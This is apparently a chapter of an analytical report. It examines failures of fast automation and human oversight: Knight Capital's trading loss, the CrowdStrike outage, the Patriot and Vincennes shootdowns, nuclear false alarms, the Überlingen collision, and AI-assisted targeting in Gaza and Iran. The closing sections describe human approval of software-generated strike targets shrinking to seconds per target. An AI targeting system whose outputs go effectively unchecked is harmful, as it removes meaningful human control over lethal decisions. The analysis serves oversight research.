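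The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, a rate that would have taken them past $2 million in less than a second. If the loss had stayed proportional to the size of the positions, an automatic stop at the limit would have cost Knight about $140,000. A real stop would also have halted some legitimate trading, but that is very unlikely to have cost anywhere near $460 million.

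Pressure to trade faster than rivals explains why no person at Knight approved each order. It doesn't explain why Knight had no automatic limit, because software, which works far faster than a person, can compare the orders leaving a router with those that entered it. The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring such controls.

Knight was also under pressure to launch quickly. It had 29 days between the approval and the start of the exchange's program, and a firm that wasn't ready would have lost that business to others at first. The deadline may have encouraged shortcuts, but the SEC did not find that Knight skipped the second check for lack of time, and a colleague's check of eight servers would hardly have delayed the launch. Knight also had no procedure telling technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. Wiener's point that people need information as well as a switch to stop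 a machine applies here, though Knight's staff could have stopped the router before they knew what was wrong.

### CrowdStrike's update

In cyber defence, the faster rival is the attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of a break-in. If attackers find a new technique, every hour before Falcon can recognise it gives them more time to try to break in.

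CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the software, including its AI models, went first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the patterns that Falcon looks for, called Rapid Response Content, skipped these stages so that they could keep pace with attackers. CrowdStrike regarded them as data, not code. An automatic checker examined each update before release, but customers could not choose when to receive it.

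At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a pattern update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then, more than 8 million machines were restarting over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, an average of over 100,000 machines a minute. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the rest, and the number of Windows machines online took about ten days to return to roughly its usual level.

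CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of pattern, introduced in February, which had 21 fields, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In tests and in the first four updates, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific match in that field. Falcon tried to read the missing value, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. The automatic checker missed the problem because it checked patterns as if the software supplied 21 values.

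CrowdStrike gave three reasons for trusting the update: the tests in March, the automatic checker and the success of four earlier updates. None of these showed what would happen when an update used the 21st field. The earlier updates had all succeeded without using it.

The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike called it part of regular operations. The company had built a fast channel for urgent threats and then used it for routine work as well. In this case the deadline was largely CrowdStrike's own choice, as it is for a bank that decides to complete every payment instantly.

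Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released each pattern update to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups, waiting between groups to see whether machines crash or raise false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, and the crashes had stopped the release there, about 80,000 computers would have failed instead of 8 million.

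Waiting also leaves the other machines unprotected for longer. Let p be the chance that an update crashes a computer, C the cost of a crash, a the chance per hour that an attacker gets in because the computer lacks the update, and B the cost of a break-in. Assuming the first group would reveal any fault, waiting h hours to update the remaining machines is worthwhile when pC is greater than haB. If one update in 1,000 is faulty and a break-in costs 100 times as much as a crash, a one-hour wait is worthwhile when the hourly risk of a break-in is below 1 in 100,000. The risk is probably below that level for an update that only collects data. If an outbreak were hitting one in 1,000 unprotected machines every hour, immediate release would be much better.

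Attackers who used AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster would raise *a*, and so strengthen the case for immediate release. They might also make emergencies so common that a company could no longer treat them as exceptions. CrowdStrike's outage involved no attacker. It shows that a defender in a hurry can do a great deal of damage alone, but it provides no evidence on how large these effects would be or how well automated defences stop AI-run attacks.

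### Four failure modes and the time available to prevent them

The accidents illustrate four ways fast automation fails. The last column of the table shows how long someone had to prevent or limit each failure.

| Failure mode | Case | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| An error repeated at speed | CrowdStrike sent the same faulty update to millions of machines. | Nearly five months after the mismatch entered Falcon |
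| Interaction between systems | In the Flash Crash, fast firms' trading raised the volume that the selling program followed. | About nine minutes before the steep fall |
| An alarm nobody owned | Knight's staff received 97 e-mails but had no duty to act on them. | 89 minutes before the market opened |
| No automatic stop | Knight's positions could pass their limit without blocking new orders. | Less than a second, at the average rate |

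Only the automatic stop had to work faster than a person can. Knight and CrowdStrike had ample time to find their errors beforehand, and Knight could have made someone responsible for its e-mails without any new technology. The interaction between firms' programs in the Flash Crash is the hardest to prevent, because nine minutes is little help if nobody can see every program. However, Waddell & Reed could have added a price limit to its own program in a moment.

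A remedy that helps in one accident can also do harm in another. An automatic stop would have saved Knight, but in the Flash Crash many firms' automatic stops took buyers out of the market at the same time. An exchange that pauses trading for everyone avoids this problem, because no firm has to trade while the others are absent. Returning to the last working version is a sensible response to a faulty update, as it was for CrowdStrike, but at Knight it spread the fault. Stops and reversals need testing in the conditions in which people will use them.

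### The days that nobody investigates

Accident reports are good evidence of how a failure happened but poor evidence of how often such failures happen. Regulators didn't report on the days when Knight's router worked, or estimate how many mistakes people would have made doing the same work by hand.

It is easy to overrate a cause when looking only at accidents. Suppose that 90% of trading firms don't have a second person check new software. Then about 90% of software disasters will happen at those firms, even if checking makes no difference. Finding out whether it helps would require comparing accident rates at firms that check and firms that don't. The case for checking at Knight is stronger, because the SEC could trace how one missed server led to the loss. Other firms can learn from this what a check might catch, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

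Warnings also look clearer after an accident. Knight's staff received 97 e-mails naming the faulty function, but the SEC's order doesn't give the number of similar messages they received on an ordinary morning. If hundreds arrived every day and none had ever mattered, ignoring them was a reasonable habit, and the fault lay with whoever designed the messages.

Comparing an accident with an uneventful day can correct some of this. Aldrich and colleagues compared the Flash Crash with 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar stress and the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any day before. Trading stayed orderly, so stress and heavy automated trading are not enough to cause a crash. A study of the crash alone could not have established this. But one calm day can't show what made the difference, because Waddell & Reed's sale was long over by then, and regulators and trading firms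 had also had 15 months to change their rules and programs.

Studying small accidents would help too, since there are more of them. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The public learned these details only because the SEC was investigating the much larger loss that followed.

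## Accident investigations in air defence, nuclear warning and aviation

In air defence, nuclear warning and aviation, a person often makes the final decision and has between half a minute and several minutes to do so, whereas nobody at Knight Capital approved each order before it went out. Accidents in these fields can therefore show whether that person helped. These accidents have the same selection problem as the trading accidents, because investigators rarely study alarms that crews handled well. But the nuclear record also includes false alarms that ended without harm.

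### Patriot batteries and allied aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work with it. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode (control by approval), while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (control by supervision). Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly.

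Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's encrypted electronic challenge, probably because of a power fault that its crew didn't know about.

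The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched in line with their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had little other information. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

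Commanders then kept the launchers on standby to get a second look at each target, but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once, and one launched an interceptor. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

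The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed the identification equipment, poor links between units and Patriot's largely automatic operation, which it judged would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

With so many friendly flights and only nine enemy missiles, even a rare mistake is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so 31% of its alarms would be false. At one mistake per 1,000 flights, 82% would be false. If the enemy fired 500 missiles instead of nine, fewer than 1% of alarms would be false at the lower error rate. A crew could therefore be right to trust the system against 500 missiles and badly wrong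 to trust the same software against nine. In the actual war, two of the 11 engagements were mistaken.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That would have helped with the F/A-18, but the crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire, and needed evidence that did not come from the same computer. Hawley was less hopeful about the remedy. He argued that a system run by a poorly trained crew is automatic in practice, and that even well-trained people are bad at watching a machine for long periods. The Army had cut crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley had warned about overreliance on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. His diagnosis fits both accidents and the experiments on automation bias, but he could not compare these crews with better-trained ones in the same war.

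After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against them.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, one of the most advanced in the world, was tracking the aircraft correctly. The Navy inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's computer tapes to reconstruct what happened.

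| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:17 | Flight 655 takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft share. The Vincennes soon detects it. |
| 10:18 | An operator picks up a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from a military aircraft still on the ground. |
| 10:19 | The ship starts sending radio warnings. |
| 10:20 | Captain Will Rogers learns of a possible F-14. |
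| 10:21 | A forward gun jams, and the ship turns hard to bring its other gun to bear on the boats. |
| 10:22 to 10:24 | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending towards the ship. The tapes show it climbing steadily. |
| 10:24 | Rogers authorises the launch. Two missiles hit the airliner about 20 seconds later, at roughly 13,500 feet. |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding. He let the aircraft come closer than he had first planned, to allow more time for warnings. The warnings on a military frequency could not reach the airliner, and those on the civil distress frequency did not identify it clearly enough for its pilots to know they were the target. A sailor looked in an airline timetable for the flight, which had left 27 minutes late, but missed it.

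The inquiry attributed the crew's mistake to stress and expectation. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark the year before. The inquiry suggested that once the crew had heard "F-14", they unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit an attack. It called this "scenario fulfillment".

The tapes prove that the spoken reports were wrong, but they do not show what the sailors were thinking. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway identified another possible cause. The ships' shared network had changed the airliner's track number and later gave the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have got accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. The ship's displays made checking harder,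 because a small readout showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that confusing displays are more likely when operators can comment only in final testing, after it is too late to change the basic design.

An automatic system might also have shot down the airliner. A correct altitude reading does not identify an aircraft, and Aegis had no display that labelled one as an airliner. Whether Aegis would have fired on its own would have depended on the rules its crew had entered, and a climbing aircraft that did not answer warnings might still have met them.

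Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and correctly judged that it was no threat. He had about as much time to decide, but his ship was not in a gunfight. American officials later acknowledged that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the boats, so its captain had helped create the conditions in which he had to decide.

### Friendly fire since 2024

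On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The first jet's crew ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's finding that the ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles after a real Houthi attack. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, but the sailors on duty did not know this. Other sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

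The investigators also found software faults, some of which affected other ships, but still held the captain responsible for a decision that was wrong given all the information available. In its own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending.

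Much less is known about friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March, local time. All six crew members survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later cited unconfirmed reports that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired on all three. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the losses as friendly fire without giving a cause.

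On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. A preliminary military investigation found that another US aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Investigators have not said publicly whether automation played a part, so the incident is not evidence for or against automation.

### Missiles that automatic defences stopped

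Patriot also served its intended purpose in 2003, when its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The board based its count on data from other sensors, which is better evidence than the crews' own reports, though its full analysis is classified. The board noted that these missiles were slower than some other ballistic missiles and did not break up in flight.

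The 1991 Gulf War is a good reason to be careful with claims about how well air defences work. The US Army first reported that Patriot had stopped most of the Iraqi Scud missiles it engaged. In 1992, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded that only about 9% of the engagements had the strongest evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead.

Automation also failed in the opposite direction in that war. *Machine Failing* discusses a battery that did not intercept a Scud. The best-known such failure killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's clock had accumulated a tiny rounding error every tenth of a second, and after about 100 hours of continuous running it was wrong by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the computer looked for it in the wrong place. No operator could have noticed this in the seconds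 available, but restarting the computer would have reset the clock. Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the strike.

Israel's Iron Dome has a far larger record. It tracks short-range rockets, predicts where they will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Israeli officials have usually reported that it intercepts about 90% of the rest. In a 2018 study, the operations researcher Michael Armstrong put the figure for the 2014 Gaza war at 59% to 75%, and estimated that the interceptions had prevented three to six deaths and 120 to 250 injuries. The estimated number of lives saved is small relative to the number of interceptions because most rockets miss people anyway, and sirens and shelters protect many of those in danger.

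There is strong evidence that these systems can destroy incoming weapons faster than people could. The number of lives they have saved is much less certain, because nobody can observe where each intercepted missile would have landed or who would have been there. The benefit also grows with the size of the warhead, so stopping one nuclear missile would matter more than stopping every rocket in the Israeli record.

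### Three nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning systems only report attacks, and people decide how to respond. American and Soviet staff faced false reports of attack at least three times in under four years.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning computers. |
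| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then larger numbers that kept changing | A 46-cent computer chip had failed. |
| 26 September 1983 | One American missile heading for the Soviet Union, then four more | A satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. |

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive in 10 to 15. During a false alarm in 1979, officers at the North American air-defence command, NORAD, needed about six minutes to establish that no missiles were coming. They checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. By then, fighters were taking off, and the president's emergency command aircraft also took off without him.

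In 1980, US bomber crews started their engines after warning screens showed incoming missiles. The numbers on the screens did not fit a developing attack, different command posts had different displays, and the sensors showed no missiles. The false warning came from a faulty chip in equipment that constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles. The chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos. Staff could quickly tell that the warning was false because they could check the sensor data without relying on the faulty equipment.

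Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, had much less to check. Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. Petrov later told interviewers that he decided within about five minutes to report a false alarm, though he was far from certain. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. He also expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not the five the system had reported. Ground radars had detected nothing, but at that point even a real missile would have been below their horizon.

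Petrov interpreted ambiguous information according to what he expected an attack to look like. The Navy inquiry blamed similar reasoning for the mistake aboard the Vincennes. Petrov's expectation was right, but it would have misled him if the Americans had planned to open with a few missiles against Soviet leaders. His case is better evidence for distrusting a new warning system than for the general reliability of human instinct. He also had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe the warning and act on it, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war.

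A calculation shows why the American officers' checks were so valuable. Suppose that a warning system raises one false alarm a year and that the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000. An alarm is then about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. Suppose also that a second, independent kind of sensor would detect 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 1 in 1,000 false alarms. If it detects nothing, the alarm is about 100,000 times more likely to be false than real. If it confirms the attack, the chances are roughly even, so even two agreeing sensors might not be enough to justify a nuclear launch.

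### Launch on warning and Perimeter

Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This keeps missiles in fixed silos from being destroyed on the ground and so may discourage an enemy from attacking them. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile if the warning turns out to be false.

Launching on warning leaves a leader very little time. Suppose that a missile flies for 30 minutes, that detecting it and briefing the president takes eight, that sending and carrying out a launch order takes another eight, and that the silos must be empty four minutes before impact. The president then has ten minutes to decide. If a submarine's missile reaches the silos in 12 minutes, the fixed steps take longer than the flight. A president in this position formally makes the decision but has almost no evidence beyond the warning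 system's output, which is close to delegating the decision to that system. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not necessarily change this, because they can be met even when the leader has only minutes to decide.

The United States has long kept the option of launching on warning while denying that it relies on that option. Its submarines can survive an attack and retaliate, and Schelling hoped that such forces would give leaders time to check a warning.

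The Soviet Union looked for another way to make retaliation certain. Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985, could send launch orders to nuclear forces even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers and the researchers who interviewed them, leaders would activate it in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would check whether links to the military's General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire as they flew across the country.

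Most informed accounts say that Perimeter, despite its nickname "Dead Hand", relied on the officers in the bunker, although Soviet designers seem to have considered a fully automatic version. Those accounts come from a few insiders, and outsiders have never been able to inspect the system. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it still existed.

Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. It would also have required actual explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a bright spot in a satellite image. But an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure could have met its conditions, and the bunker officers would have had little information to help them recognise the mistake. By keeping Perimeter secret during the Cold War, the Soviet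 government also gave up the deterrent effect that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. This suggests that Perimeter's main purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders.

### Collision avoidance between airliners

Airline pilots may also have only seconds to act, but they face no rival. Most large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, height and closing speed from the replies. It then divides distance by closing speed to get the time to a possible collision. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each are almost nine nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they would collide.

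At cruising height, TCAS first warns pilots that another aircraft is near. If the danger continues, it gives an instruction, typically about 35 seconds before the closest approach. The two aircraft's systems have to choose opposite directions, because two aircraft that both climb may still collide. The first system to choose "climb" sends the other a message that rules out climbing, so the other chooses "descend". If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. The pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they are expected to begin within about five seconds, so the decision is still delegated to TCAS.

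On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, most of them children. German investigators reconstructed the last minute before the collision.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend. |
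| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of this, tells the Tupolev again to descend. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Both aircraft had been at 36,000 feet. They both descended and collided because the Boeing's crew followed the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The investigators found that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's instruction would probably have worked on its own too, because the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet and a Boeing that stayed level would have passed well above it.

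The controller was working alone at two screens. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so he could not know that he was contradicting them. Western airlines generally taught pilots to obey TCAS, while the Tupolev's manual gave more weight to air traffic control. A similar conflict between TCAS and a controller had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide in January 2001, but the international rules were still unclear 17 months later.

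The International Civil Aviation Organization then made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one aircraft isn't complying.

A common standard was possible because both crews want to avoid a collision. Neither gains by climbing when the other climbs, so once everyone knows the rule, nobody has a reason to break it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, which needs a shared rule but not the constant enforcement that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Airliners can also safely broadcast their positions to everyone. A military aircraft that did so would help the enemy, who could also copy any friendly signal they knew, so armed forces rely on encrypted identification of the kind that failed in the Tornado. The civil system works only if every aircraft takes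 part. In 2006, an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil because the jet's transponder was not transmitting. Neither crew got a warning, and 154 people died.

### When a person in the decision helped

More time did not reliably produce better decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have decided correctly if it had waited, but Rogers, on the Vincennes, had over three minutes and was still wrong. NORAD's officers needed six minutes to reach the right conclusion. The clearest difference is that NORAD's officers could check the alarm against evidence that did not pass through the faulty equipment, whereas the Patriot crew had no such check on its screen. The Vincennes had correct data, but crew members reported it wrongly by voice while they were fighting another battle.

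Several reports that agree can all be wrong if they share a source or an assumption. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorised fire that wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos argues that people should keep making such decisions in ground combat, and that autonomous weapons may suit simpler settings such as structured airspace. TCAS supports the second point, but the Patriot and Vincennes cases show that wartime airspace can be very complex.

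The danger of pausing to think also depended on what happened in the meantime. American commanders in 1979 could prepare their forces without firing, so a few minutes of doubt did little harm. At Überlingen, a few seconds of doubt could be fatal, and a second opinion made things worse because it reached only one of the crews. In such cases, people can still help by writing the rule in advance and making sure everyone has the same one.

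In air defence, the value of a person's approval depends heavily on how many alarms are false. Suppose a crew catches half of the false alarms but also wrongly holds fire on a tenth of the real ones. If 80 of 100 alarms are false, the crew spares 40 friendly aircraft and lets two missiles through. If only five are false, it spares two or three aircraft and lets nine or ten missiles through. Hawley also accepted that a mass missile attack calls for a high level of automation, but his reason was that so many missiles could overwhelm human operators. The same battery may need its automatic mode one day and human approval the next, and a commander has to choose before the alarms begin.

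## Reports on AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran describe people approving strikes very quickly with the help of software. Unlike a Patriot crew or a ship's captain, who have little time because something is coming towards them, an armed force planning an air strike usually chooses when to attack, and its target is often a building that will still be there the next day. Much of the pressure seems to come instead from the number of targets, which software can propose faster than people can check.

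### From data to an approved strike

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is a good example of decision-support software for targeting. Accounts by NDTV and by Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, suggest roughly five steps:

- Maven gathers satellite images, intercepted signals and other data.
- Machine-learning models pick out objects and give each possible target a confidence score.
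- Likely targets go into a queue for military staff to consider.
- For each confirmed target, the software suggests weapons and ranks the ways to strike.
- A commander orders the strike or asks for higher approval.

Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley.

A high confidence score might mean that an object looks very much like a missile launcher, but it doesn't make a strike lawful or wise. Similarly, the Lieber Institute at West Point notes that facial recognition can match a face to a name but can't establish whether the person is a civilian or a fighter who has surrendered.

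The commander at the end of this process formally decides, but may in effect be delegating the choice, because commanders see only the options that earlier steps kept. An article in War on the Rocks calls this problem the "triage trap". If commanders' screens show the same records the software used, rereading those records won't reveal an error in them, and commanders may have too little time to check other sources.

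### Lavender and the Gospel

The main evidence from Gaza is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the army relied on it almost completely.

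Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings to bomb. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people Lavender had marked returned home, often to their families.

The best-known figure in Abraham's report is the roughly 20 seconds an officer spent on each target before authorising a bombing. In the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the officer used this time mainly to check that the target was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. The figure comes from one officer's description of their own routine, so it isn't an average for the army.

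The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) puts the reported error rate at 10%. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people Lavender marked, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. Checking that a target is male would catch women marked by mistake but almost none of the men.

According to Abraham, the army approved this way of working about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. The sample gave an estimate of the error rate but didn't identify the mistakes among the remaining names. The army had in effect accepted that error rate in advance, and the officer's 20-second check did little to reduce it. Although a person approved every strike, this is closer to control by preset rules than to control by approval.

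The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and that procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. UPI (2024) argued that because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, a database of supposed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets.

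Part of the disagreement may arise because the military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the military and the officers can't both be right about whether an AI system identified suspected fighters. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims. Six first-hand accounts are still much better evidence than one, though the same journalist reported all six. The military's reply is on the record, but it gives no figures on how long reviews took or how often analysts rejected a name.

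Israel reportedly used AI-supported targeting in Gaza mainly because of the number of decisions involved. In a 2021 book quoted by Progressive Hub, the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Hamas did not have a faster targeting system that Israel had to match. Gaza is therefore evidence of how approval can weaken when there are too many cases, but only weak evidence about the pressure to keep up with a faster rival.

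### Maven in the Iran war

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). The Washington Post, quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), attributed the pace partly to AI.

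By April, Central Command had counted more than 13,000 targets. Cooper (2026), in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*, later reported over 13,500 strikes in 38 days, or about 355 a day. The first day was therefore nearly three times as busy as the average day, and any shortage of time for review was probably worst then.

Officials have consistently said that people made the decisions. Cooper promised that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, in a March video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He also said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI first screened the data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not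 making lethal decisions".

Critics doubt that having a person make the final decision is enough. At a congressional human-rights hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses argued that someone can press an approval button without really controlling an AI-enabled decision. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) also reported calls for systems that auditors can examine, and an inspector general's concerns about the loss of staff and data for tracking civilian harm. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 groups, told Manson that AI can make the separation between recommending a strike and carrying it out "dangerously thin".

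The officials' statements don't answer this criticism, because they identify who made the final decision but not how long that person had to decide, what evidence they saw or how many targets they turned down.

### How many people a proper review would take

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, because several people can review different targets at once and planners chose many of the first day's targets before the war. The War on the Rocks article treats 86 seconds as the time available for each decision, which would be true only if one person made every decision in turn that day.

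Staffing is therefore a better measure. The table shows the work needed to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, with one reviewer per target.

| Time per target | Total reviewer-hours | People working at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | Less than one |
| 86 seconds | 24 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |

The figure of 1,000 targets comes from the war in Iran, and the 20 seconds comes from the war in Gaza. Nobody has reported that American reviewers spent 20 seconds on each Iranian target. The 30 minutes is only an illustration.

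Keeping 21 people at work around the clock would take about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If the reviews started ten days before the war, seven people working eight hours a day would be enough. A serious review might need an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and others. If five specialists each spent half an hour on every target, the work would occupy 32 people for those ten days. Trained reviewers might have been difficult to find, but their number would have been small compared with the roughly 50,000 service members Central Command had in the region in March.

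The same is true of Gaza. Spending half an hour reviewing each of Lavender's 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about 26 people working around the clock for a month. An army can reasonably decide that those people are more useful elsewhere, but then it is choosing to review quickly.

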